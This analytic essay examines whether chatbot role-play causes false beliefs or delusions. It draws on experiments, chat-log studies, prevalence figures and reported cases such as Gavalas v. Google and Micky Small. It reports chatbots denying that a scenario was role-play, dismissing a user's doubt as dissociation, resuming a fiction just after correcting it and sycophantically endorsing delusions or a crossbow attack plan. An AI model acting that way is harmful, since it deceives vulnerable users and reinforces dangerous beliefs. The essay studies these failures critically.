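In two studies, people developed fiction with a language model. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues had participants spend six or seven minutes writing a story about their own lives. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people in total, the story was about a 14-month wait for a specialist's appointment caused by cuts to medical training grants. In the second, with 894, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's day. The system wrote an opening from details that participants gave about themselves, then suggested a few words whenever they paused.

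Other participants read a story by an expert on the same subject, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then rated how relevant the issue felt to their own life. Writing a personal story raised this rating by 0.36 and 0.38 in standardised units compared with reading the expert's story, and by 0.80 and 0.90 compared with unrelated writing.

Opinions about policy changed less consistently. The satellite story increased support for spending on satellite security and related policies by 0.54 compared with reading and 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. The effects on support for science funding were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the second wasn't statistically significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest this is because people already had firmer opinions about science funding. In the first experiment, the story changed people's opinions more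 if they knew less about the subject. By the same reasoning, a user who knows nothing about Cold War Trieste may be easier to influence than one who grew up there.

These changes aren't necessarily mistakes. Someone who realises while writing that their bank card depends on satellites has learned something useful, and can reasonably care more about protecting satellites. To measure the mistake about status, the team would have had to ask whether participants now believed an invented detail, such as the 14-month wait. Some participants criticised that wait as unrealistic, so they were checking at least part of the story against what they knew. Another noticed that the system had suggested phoning an aunt who had died.

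Participants accepted only 4,068 of the system's 23,496 suggestions, and those who accepted more didn't feel closer to the issue or change their opinions more. The system mostly supplied physical details, such as streets and kitchens, while participants supplied thoughts and feelings. This division might help people work out later which parts they wrote, but nobody tested their memory.

In *A Day in Their Shoes* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 100 people in China played a text game with GPT-4o about a day in the life of a janitor, firefighter, police officer or caregiver. Participants rated their knowledge of the job before and after, and most ratings rose. In interviews, 15 of them talked about the game as a source of information. One had thought that firefighters "just put out fires" and now believed they knew better.

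They may well have been right, since people who did these jobs had helped to improve the game. But Yuan and colleagues didn't check which details participants now believed or whether those details were accurate. The study also had no comparison group, and people who have just spent time on a game about caregivers may rate their knowledge higher whatever they learned. One player did distinguish the game from the real job. In the game, he had chosen to celebrate his child's birthday, but he said a real police officer might have had to stay on duty.

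### Seeing the chatbot as human-like

The longest of these experiments concerns the mistake about what the speaker is. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chat group could talk about anything. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated the chatbot or the games on human-like qualities, including whether Replika "has consciousness of itself".

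Among the 155 people who finished, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, relationships or social health. People who had a stronger desire for company or support on the first day later rated the chatbot as more human-like, with a correlation of .40. Loneliness didn't predict these ratings. People who saw Replika as more human-like also said that the chats had affected their relationships more, usually for the better, but their ratings weren't linked to a separate measure of social health.

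This doesn't show that three weeks of chatting made people think Replika was conscious. Participants gave their first ratings after a week of use, so there was no baseline for measuring change. People who already believed that AI systems have agency gave higher ratings, which suggests that some held the belief before they started chatting. Word-game players also attributed some human-like qualities to their games, so a high rating may partly reflect people speaking loosely.

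Guingrich and Graziano didn't ask what people remembered from their chats or whether they believed any of it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have had people role-play with a chatbot for weeks and then tested their source memory or beliefs. Ranjan and colleagues recorded 3,456 reality monitoring trials from language models in their first experiment, but nobody seems to have given role-play users an equivalent test. This is the central gap in the evidence, because every study of chatbot users described here lacks something the worry depends on.

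| Study | Time with the chatbot | Last test | What the test measured | Was the content openly fictional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zindulka and colleagues | One session | After a week | Who produced an idea | No |
| Chan and colleagues | 10–20 minutes | After a week | Whether a detail was in a real video | No |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | One discussion | Same session | Whether a point was in a real article | No |
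| Costello and colleagues | One conversation | Same session | Belief in a claim | No |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | 6–7 minutes | Same session | Closeness and opinions | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | One game | Same session | Self-rated knowledge of a job | Yes |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Day 21 | How human-like the chatbot seemed | Not by design |

We can't fill the gap by combining these results. Participants had little reason to doubt the police chatbot or to expect invented evidence about a conspiracy, while a role-play user has agreed in advance that the chatbot will make things up. This could make false beliefs much rarer after role-play than in these experiments. But role-play can go on for weeks, far longer than the minutes in which those beliefs formed.

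A direct test would give one group invented details about a real place within a long role-play, a second group the same details as plain answers, and a third group none of them. Everyone would rate the invented details, mixed with some true ones, as true or false beforehand and again weeks later. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the fictional frame protects against false belief, and comparing the first with the third would show whether any false belief remains. A study of this length should be feasible, since Guingrich and Graziano kept 85% of their participants for three weeks for a base payment of $110 each.

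## What happened when users asked whether the story was real?

Nobody has run a direct experiment on long chats in which it is unclear whether the content is fiction, so the closest evidence comes from people whose chats went badly. In three cases from 2025, the question of whether the content was real or fictional came up in the chat. A man in Florida asked Gemini whether they were role-playing. A screenwriter in California asked ChatGPT whether what it told her about her past lives was real. A woman looking for traces of her dead brother told ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy", and its replies mixed warnings with encouragement. All three came to hold beliefs far more serious than a belief in a listening post in an attic, and the man died.

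### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, who was 36, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. He was going through a divorce and had pleaded not guilty to a criminal charge, though his father said he had no known mental-health problems. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said Gavalas became convinced that the chatbot was sentient. Gavalas died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father, Joel, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026.

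Joel Gavalas found about 2,000 printed pages of chat logs. The complaint quotes excerpts from them, but the Miami Herald points out in *Lawsuit* that it doesn't include full transcripts or their context. Jargon (2026) reviewed transcripts for the Wall Street Journal article *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*. Google gave its side in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* and in replies to reporters, some of which Chow (2026) quotes in the Time article *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*.

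| What Gemini reportedly told Gavalas | Who reports it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| That this was not role-play, and that his question was a "classic dissociation response" | The family's lawyers | Excerpts in the complaint |
| Several times, that it was a language model in a fictional role-play | Jargon | Transcripts |
| "Many times", that it was an AI | Google | Company statement |
| "Many times", to contact a crisis line | Google | Company statement |
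| In the final conversation, a couple of times, to seek help | Jargon | Transcripts |

Who started the fiction is in dispute. According to the complaint, Gemini took on a persona that Gavalas hadn't asked for, soon after he paid for a more advanced version. Google told Time that the chats were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. Accounts also differ on who chose the persona's name, Xia. Jargon and IBTimes UK report that Gavalas did, while AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, which summarises the complaint, states that the chatbot began calling itself Xia. Even if Gavalas chose the name, that would be weak evidence that he asked for a story, since people name chatbots without wanting one.

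Gavalas asked his question in August, before the worst of what followed. According to the complaint, Gemini answered, "Is this a 'role playing experience'? No." If Google is right that this was role-play, and the lawyers have quoted the exchange fairly, Gemini gave a false answer to a direct question. If it wasn't role-play, Gemini was presenting its claims about being a conscious wife as fact.

A chatbot's false denial that it is role-playing is easy to explain, because chatbots continue the story and most characters in a thriller would say no if asked whether it was all a game. They might well add that the other person is under strain. Calling the question a symptom of dissociation, a psychiatric term for feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings, is worse than simply denying the role-play because it also gives the user a reason to distrust their next doubt.

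Gemini may have answered differently on different days, so the denial and the reminders could both be genuine. Jargon doesn't quote or date the reminders, so they could have come before the August question, after it, or both. It also reports only that "the scenario resumed", without saying who resumed it. If Gavalas did, either the reminder hadn't persuaded him or he didn't want to stop. If Gemini resumed it unprompted, Gavalas saw the chatbot withdraw its own correction. The transcripts also show Gemini trying at times to end the conversation.

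Google's written statement mentions only that Gemini "clarified that it was AI". This AI disclosure wouldn't have contradicted what Gavalas believed, since he already thought he had married an AI. According to the complaint summary reproduced in Wallman's *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*, he thought he was in love with a fully sentient artificial superintelligence. Jargon describes reminders that the exchange was fictional, which were more relevant.

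The transcripts also cast doubt on parts of the complaint. MLex's *Google sued by Florida family alleging AI chatbot coached suicide* (2026) reports the lawyers' allegation that Google designed Gemini to "never break character", but Gemini evidently broke character several times. The complaint, as quoted by CBS News, also alleges that "no self-harm detection was triggered". This is hard to reconcile with the referrals in the final conversation, or with the complaint's own count of 38 "sensitive query" flags on the account. The lawyers may mean that none of this led Google to step in.

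Meanwhile, the story kept referring to real places. According to the complaint, Gemini sent Gavalas to a storage facility near Miami airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, which was to become its body. He went there armed. The facility was real, but the truck never came. On a later mission a door code didn't work, and Gemini told him that someone had compromised the mission and he should withdraw.

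Edelson argues that the real addresses strengthened the delusion, because a missing building "could have tipped him off". He is arguing a case, but the point is reasonable. Gander and colleagues' first check, whether the content is possible, can't rule out a building that someone is standing in front of. Still, finding the building was only weak evidence that the robot was real, because a model trained on real addresses can put one in an invented plot. The missing truck was much better evidence against the story, but Gemini's next messages explained it away.

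Gavalas also sent Gemini a photo of an SUV's licence plate. The complaint quotes the reply as "Plate received. Running it now", followed by a claim that the vehicle came from the Miami operation and that agents had followed him home. He seems to have been looking for a fact from outside the story, but the reply continued the fiction.

No court appears to have ruled on what happened. Google moved to dismiss the suit in May 2026, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs aren't a suitable subject for product-liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The latest reported step is Google's July reply, which also relies on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). A motion to dismiss argues that a claim fails in law even if the alleged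 facts are true, so these filings don't help decide between the two accounts of the chats.

CTV News lists several measures that Joel Gavalas wants the court to impose, including a ban on AI systems presenting themselves as sentient and a requirement that Google's AI end conversations that involve self-harm. None of these would require a chatbot to answer truthfully when a user asks whether a scenario is role-play. Since the suit, Google has made its crisis-line feature more prominent and said that it trained Gemini not to act as a human-like companion.

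### Micky Small's two appointments

Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter, was using ChatGPT to work on scripts in spring 2025. By her account, it suddenly told her that she had created a way for it to communicate with her, and that it had been with her "through lifetimes". Bond (2026) tells her story for NPR in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, based partly on transcripts that Small shared.

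Small already believed in past lives, but she says she "did not prompt role play" and never asked about her own. She first thought the chatbot's claims were crazy. She says that she repeatedly asked the chatbot, which called itself Solara, whether they were real, and that it always said they were. She was soon talking to it for more than ten hours a day, and its insistence made her think that "maybe this could be true".

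ChatGPT then told Small that she would meet her soulmate, whom she had supposedly known in 87 earlier lives, on 27 April at a nature preserve, beside a bench overlooking the sea. She went to look beforehand and couldn't find the bench. The chatbot replied that it had got the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. This reply made the missing bench seem like a small mistake about the location rather than a reason to doubt the meeting itself.

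Nobody came. When Small asked what had happened, the chatbot switched from Solara's voice to the generic one it normally starts with. It told her that if it had led her to believe something would happen in real life, "that's actually not true". This was a clear reminder that the story was fiction, and the soulmate's failure to appear at the beach supported it. But soon afterwards, according to Small, the chatbot returned to Solara's voice and told her that the soulmate hadn't been ready and that she had been brave to come.

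The reminder failed to end the episode, partly because ChatGPT started the story again just after correcting Small, who was sobbing in her car. She also badly wanted the story to be true. By then, ChatGPT was promising her a creative partner and a way into Hollywood as well as a wife.

The chatbot set a second meeting for 3:14 p.m. on 24 May at a bookstore in Los Angeles. Again, nobody came. When Small confronted the chatbot, it replied that it had led her there twice. This time she didn't go back to believing it. She read through her old conversations, found news reports about people with similar experiences and talked to her therapist. She still uses chatbots, but forces them back into what she calls "assistant mode" when she feels drawn in.

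The second admission may not deserve the credit, because it came together with a second failed prediction and the first admission had achieved little. It also did little to return the conversation to plain fact. "Maybe I'm just the voice that betrayed you" is a theatrical line, and although the message gave up the soulmate, it still presented the chatbot as someone who could lie to her and regret it.

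Bond quotes transcripts for the first appointment and the final confrontation. Small herself is the source for how the story began and what questions she asked along the way. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study often misremembered whether an idea was theirs or the chatbot's. They couldn't reread their logs, but Small has reread hers, so her account deserves more trust than memory alone.

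She may also be right that she never asked for role-play, but that wouldn't mean ChatGPT produced the persona from nothing. A user can change a chatbot's role without meaning to, and ChatGPT had been helping her with screenplays. Any connection between the scripts and Solara is a guess.

### "Magical realism energy"

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), by psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a user, Ms. A, who supplied the fictional cue herself. She was 26, worked in medicine and understood how language models work, though she hadn't used chatbots before. She had a history of depression and anxiety and took a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but she had never been psychotic or manic.

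After 36 hours on call without enough sleep, she began using GPT-4o. She asked it mundane questions, but also asked about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, and whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night she gave the chatbot more details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

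Magical realism is fiction in which impossible things happen in an ordinary setting and the characters treat them as ordinary. Asking a chatbot to use it is close to asking it to blur the line between fiction and reality. The case report doesn't describe Ms. A asking whether the result was fiction, and she may have used the phrase to try to get at something real.

ChatGPT told her it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. But it also produced a long list of "digital footprints" from his life online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

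The warnings were accurate, but they didn't address Ms. A's main question, which was whether her brother had left a digital self for her to find. ChatGPT denied that his consciousness could be downloaded and confirmed that people could build a program that sounded like him. Neither point bears much on whether he had left one. The only relevant line the report quotes is about a door that was waiting for her to knock "in the right rhythm", which a hopeful reader would take to mean that he had.

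A software engineer will naturally have left traces online, whether or not he had planned anything for his sister. The list of footprints may still have seemed like outside confirmation, much as the storage facility did in Miami.

A few hours later, Ms. A was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. She found the newer GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic.

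Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot clearly helped the first delusion to form, and Pierre told Live Science that "the idea only arose during the night of immersive chatbot use". But they acknowledge that the second episode developed largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which supports the view that the chatbot's role was partly coincidental. Sleep loss, the stimulant, her mood disorder and what she called a longstanding tendency towards "magical thinking" could all have contributed.

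Pierre and colleagues also suggest that a willingness to suspend disbelief or "deliberately engage in speculative fantasy" might make someone vulnerable, which would make a taste for role-play itself a possible risk factor. One patient isn't enough to test this suggestion.

### Asking the storyteller

Each of the three people relied on a single chatbot for both the story and any correction to it. Gavalas asked Gemini, which was also producing the story, whereas someone reading a novel can ask a librarian whether a listening post in it existed. If a chatbot first describes something as real and later as fiction, both statements come from the same source, so the user has no obvious reason to prefer the second.

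Some plots make a correction easier to dismiss. According to the complaint, Gavalas believed he was helping to free Gemini from captivity. In such a story, a sudden message that Gemini is only a language model could seem to come from its captors. None of the published excerpts shows that he read the reminders this way, but a reminder might work better if it appeared outside the character's chat bubble.

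Users can also look for evidence outside the chat, as Gavalas and Small did. They travelled to the places the chatbot named and saw that what it had promised wasn't there. When they asked the chatbot why, it gave them an explanation. Small stopped believing only when a second meeting failed. She then reread her conversations to work out for herself what had happened. Ms. A needed medical treatment, and nothing in the report suggests that a better-worded warning would have been enough once she was ill.

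### How far three cases can go

These cases became public because something went wrong. Someone who asks whether a story is real, is told it isn't and accepts the answer has no reason to contact a reporter or a lawyer. To work out whether a truthful answer helps, we would need to know how many users kept believing and how many stopped, both among those who got such an answer and among those who didn't. The three cases involve a few people who kept believing, at least for a while, and don't show how many others there were. A larger study, which analysed the chat logs of 19 users, has a similar limitation because it recruited people who reported harm.

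The cases also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Gavalas was under severe personal stress, Small had believed in past lives for years, and Ms. A had barely slept. Some people in those circumstances become deluded without using a chatbot, though many never become deluded at all.

The records also vary in reliability. The excerpts in the Gavalas complaint come from the plaintiff's lawyers and the summary comes from Google, the defendant, so both sources have a stake in the lawsuit. Small reconstructed her story after she had stopped believing it and knew how it ended. Ms. A's case is the best documented of the three, because the UCSF psychiatrists had her logs and examined her medical history, but it also has the most possible medical explanations.

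In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues wrote in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* that the evidence on psychosis linked to chatbots still consisted mainly of case reports, viewpoints and simulations. They searched hospital records to estimate how common this psychosis is, but these records usually won't show whether the patient asked the chatbot if the story was real, or what the chatbot answered.

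## Are these failures of reality monitoring, or something else?

Micky Small seems to have remembered that she heard about her soulmate from ChatGPT. She asked whether it was real and wrongly believed the answer. This was a belief error, because she accepted the claim while knowing where it came from. A user who forgets that the listening post in Trieste came from a story, and so remembers it as local history, has made a source error.

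Reality monitoring explains source errors. Researchers have at least three other explanations for delusions that develop during chatbot use, and none requires anyone to forget a source.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reality monitoring | The user loses track of what belonged to the story | Users misremember story material as factual answers, and drop it when they reread the chat |
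| Feedback loop | User and chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs | Belief grows with agreement, even in users who remember exactly who said what |
| Distributed delusion | The deluded thinking runs across user and chatbot | The belief depends on continued access to the chatbot |
| Existing vulnerability | Illness, mania, drugs or lost sleep cause the delusion, and the chatbot supplies its content | Similar episodes happen without a chatbot, but with different content |

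### Agreement without forgetting

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback loop. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Suppose a user suspects that colleagues are leaving them out. The chatbot tends to agree, partly because developers trained it on people's ratings and people like to hear that they are right. The user becomes more certain, and their next message shows it. That message joins the context window, so the chatbot's next reply starts from a stronger version of the suspicion.

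The researchers tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. The user always began by wondering why their team hadn't invited them to lunch. A separate copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. More paranoia in one side's message predicted more in the other's next message, with a coefficient of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

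Two language models can produce the loop, but this is weak evidence about people. The team told the chatbot what attitude to take, and in some conversations told it to reinforce paranoia. The simulated user also had no friends to consult between messages. Dohnány and colleagues describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, goes further and treats the delusion as something that user and chatbot do together. Osler adapts the thought experiment about Otto, who relies on a notebook as his memory. In Osler's version, a chatbot replaces the notebook and lists an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" among Otto's favourite places in New York. Otto then "remembers" the museum, which is close to an ordinary source error because he takes the chatbot's invention for part of his own past.

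Osler's other main example is a belief error. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told Sarai, his companion on the Replika app, that he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*. Sarai replied that it was impressed and called his plan "very wise". Clinicians later judged that he was psychotic. Chail took his identity from films, but nothing suggests he forgot that they were films. On Osler's reading, he used Sarai both as a planning tool and as a companion whose approval made the delusion feel shared. He could have got that approval without believing Sarai was a person.

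A standard objection to theories of this type, from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that something can constantly affect a person's thinking without being part of it. It's also hard to think of an observation that would decide between Osler's account and that of Dohnány and colleagues. If a user loses access to the chatbot and the delusion fades, Osler can say that part of the thinking has gone, and Dohnány and colleagues can say that the reinforcement has stopped. Osler's account is still useful because it suggests what to measure, such as how much a user trusts the chatbot, how often they consult it and how far it adapts to them.

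### When the illness comes first

Psychosis often follows a shock in someone who was already vulnerable. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* lists a first experience with a strong drug, a breakup and a sudden death as examples. A chatbot could be another trigger, or it could only supply the content of the delusion. Delusions have featured technology for at least a century. In 1919, Viktor Tausk described the delusion of an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to the patient's bed.

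In some recent cases the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment. The chatbot can't have started his delusions, though it may have made them harder to treat. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) attributes a man's mania to drugs. A chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice.

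Other cases have too many possible causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers. Her parents found thousands of messages going back three months. But she also arrived at hospital with a mild fever, a fast heartbeat, confusion and total insomnia, after a week of cold symptoms.

Psychosis could also make people use chatbots more. A UCSF psychiatrist calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Case reports alone can't show whether chatbot use leads to psychosis or the reverse.

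The vulnerability and feedback explanations are compatible, and Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) provisionally combine them in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*. They propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. This seems more plausible than either explanation alone, but it's also harder to refute, because almost any case will include some vulnerability and some agreement from the chatbot.

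### What 19 people's chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs collected from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. Many came from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages. Where the model was known, it was usually GPT-4o. A Gemini model labelled each message using 28 categories, and on a test sample its labels matched the majority view of three human raters 78% of the time.

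It judged that 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and that the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its own. The coding rules for sentience count any claim to emotions or intentions, including "I love you", and don't exclude lines spoken in character, so the 21.2% is not a measure of how often the chatbot made sincere-sounding declarations of consciousness. The rules for delusional messages do exclude fiction and games.

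That exclusion was hard to apply. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to get the labelling model to separate role-play from sincere statements. Even so, in a check of 20 user messages, a majority of the three human raters rejected four of the 12 that the model had marked as delusional. The raters were all familiar with the rules, but they were unanimous on only 13 of the 20. They saw just three earlier messages, so a chatbot with the whole conversation has more context. But if careful readers often can't tell whether a user is role-playing, we should expect chatbots to get it wrong too.

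Several of the logs involve fiction:

- One user discussed science fiction and came to think they were a character with supernatural powers.
- Another wrote screenplays and had the chatbot play a recurring character. When it produced love letters, the user developed romantic feelings for it.
- A third wrote stories about cosmology, asked the chatbot to play a prophet, and eventually identified it with a mystical being from the texts.

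These are probably the documented cases closest to the worry about immersive role-play. But most of the 19 summaries describe other subjects, such as physics, inventions, mathematics or mental health. One user began with career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. So fiction is one of several subjects that can lead to harm. Without logs from people who came to no harm, we can't tell whether it's riskier than physics.

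The screenwriter's case doesn't look like a source error. Someone who spends weeks writing a character and then asks a chatbot to play it presumably knows where the character came from. If the screenwriter made a mistake beyond falling in love, it was about what they were talking to. The science-fiction user's case fits reality monitoring better, because the user came to believe a fictional identity was real. But we can't tell from the summary whether the user had forgotten how the idea began, or remembered and thought the fiction had turned out to be true.

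### Who influences whom?

If the chatbot only supplies content, its messages shouldn't help predict whether the user will say something delusional next, once we know what the user has already said. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested this on logs from the same 19 people.

Their model estimates the chance that each message will endorse a delusion. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

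log-odds = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

For a user's message, z₁ is the remaining influence of the user's own earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's. Each new delusional message increases the relevant z, which then shrinks by a fixed proportion every turn. The β values set how strongly each influence counts. The chatbot's messages have a matching equation, so there are four paths of influence in total.

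| Path | Strength (β) | Turns for half the influence to fade | Average influence across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

With no earlier influence, a typical user has about a 5% chance of sending a delusional message. A delusional message from the chatbot raises that to about 15% when its influence is strongest. A delusional message from the user raises the chatbot's chance of sending one from about 7% to 96%, so the chatbot follows the user almost at once. But the user's influence fades so fast that after about two turns the chatbot's effect on the user is larger.

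The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it, a pattern Mehta and colleagues compare to a flywheel. This is awkward for role-play, because a user who spends weeks on a spy story wants the chatbot to play the spymaster consistently.

When the team removed the path from chatbot to user and refitted the model, it fitted much worse (likelihood-ratio statistic 2,988, three degrees of freedom). This is strong evidence that the path improves prediction, but it doesn't show that the path is strong, because with about 390,000 messages even a modest effect would produce a huge statistic. The average influence of 0.38 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5.

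Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that better prediction doesn't prove cause. A user who is becoming manic might write more delusional messages for weeks whatever the chatbot replies. Labelling errors could also affect the result. If the labelling model misses a delusional message from the user but catches the chatbot's reply repeating the same idea, the reply will help predict the user's next message simply because it reveals what the user already thought. The statistical model treats every label as correct, so it can't allow for this. The result favours the feedback loop over the view that chatbots merely supply content, but less decisively than the statistic suggests.

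The study also can't test reality monitoring. It records what people wrote, and someone who has forgotten that an idea came from a story could write the same message as someone who remembers and believes it anyway.

### A delusion that began with a diary

In 2025, a Danish man in his twenties became manic and delusional, although neither he nor his relatives had a history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks and his master's thesis. About three months before he was hospitalized, he uploaded roughly 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he later told the newspaper Weekendavisen.

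Over the next four weeks, he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement, which he and ChatGPT called "the Herd". He thought he could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT encouraged him, linked his ideas to world events and urged him to keep them secret from people who wouldn't understand. He contacted several politicians and spent two days roaming the grounds of the Danish parliament.

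He had asked ChatGPT for an assessment of himself and took the answers as sincere, so there was no story for him to mistake for fact. ChatGPT seemed to know him because he had just uploaded his diary, and he is very unlikely to have forgotten doing that. The feedback loop explains this case much better than a failure of reality monitoring does.

Vulnerability is harder to rule out. He was under strain from his thesis, serious illness in his family and a foot injury that kept him from exercising. A first manic episode often comes in early adulthood, so a clean history at his age is weaker evidence against vulnerability than it would be at 50. He seems less likely than Ms. A to have lost sleep, since his smartwatch recorded about eight hours a night, although his family had noticed him sleeping less on a trip two months before his admission.

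He uploaded the diary about a month before his family noticed a marked change, which supports a role for ChatGPT. But sending a chatbot 200 pages about himself and then talking to it intensely could also have been an early sign of mania. His symptoms seemed to ease in hospital while he was still using ChatGPT, which would suggest that the chatbot wasn't the main thing sustaining them. However, he later said that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get discharged.

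He recovered without taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed, and seven months after leaving hospital he was well and in full-time work. He is sure that the episode would not have happened without ChatGPT, and the psychiatrists who wrote up his case agree. They may be right, but they can't know how he would have coped that spring without it.

### How common is it?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimate: about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, this would be about 560,000 people. OpenAI cautions that its estimates are rough.

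OpenAI's figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill, because some users would show signs of psychosis every week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of people worldwide. To estimate the extra risk, OpenAI would need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

Hospital records are closer to a count of harm. Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, from December 2022 to April 2026, and found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use. In Denmark, researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Moore and colleagues report that 38 of them (0.07%) may have been harmed by a chatbot, but that figure covers any harm to mental health, not only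 psychosis.

The convergence Bergson and colleagues see between their figure and OpenAI's doesn't mean much, because theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of all users in a single week. Hospital notes also miss cases. The Danish man told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about it. ChatGPT's role came out only about six months after his discharge, when he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist.

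Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis. The share was 18% among 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI in harmless ways, such as looking up recipes. The early phase of illness may therefore be a time of particular risk. With so few patients, though, the true share in the first group could plausibly be from about 42% to 76%, and clinicians may ask more about recent habits when someone becomes psychotic for the first time.

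Of the 28 patients, 24 had already received outpatient psychiatric treatment and 25 had taken psychiatric medication, so the 61% does not show that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. The raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 patients and had brought on new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. This supports an explanation that combines vulnerability and feedback.

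The raters also had a category for harmful narratives that a user and chatbot develop together, but they put nobody in it. This is probably because a doctor's note that a patient "talks to ChatGPT a lot" doesn't contain enough detail to identify such a case, though it might also mean that these cases are rare.

### Telling a source error from a belief error

Most of the severe cases look like belief errors. Chail and the Danish man believed things that a chatbot had encouraged, and nothing suggests that either had lost track of who said what. Gavalas and Small both asked whether the story was real, so they had at least considered that it might not be. The users who fell in love with a chatbot were wrong, if anything, about what they were talking to. This fits the patient studies, which link source errors more firmly to hearing voices than to delusions. Currie's theory doesn't require a source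 error either.

Source errors better explain smaller mistakes, such as the listening post in Trieste or Otto's museum. People don't go to hospital or join a support group over these, so their absence from the case reports is very weak evidence of how common they are.

A source error could also lead to a belief error. A user who misremembers their own suspicion as the chatbot's, as participants in *The AI Memory Gap* sometimes did with their ideas, will count one opinion as two. If this happens often, people who make more source errors should be more susceptible to the feedback loop, but nobody seems to have tested this.

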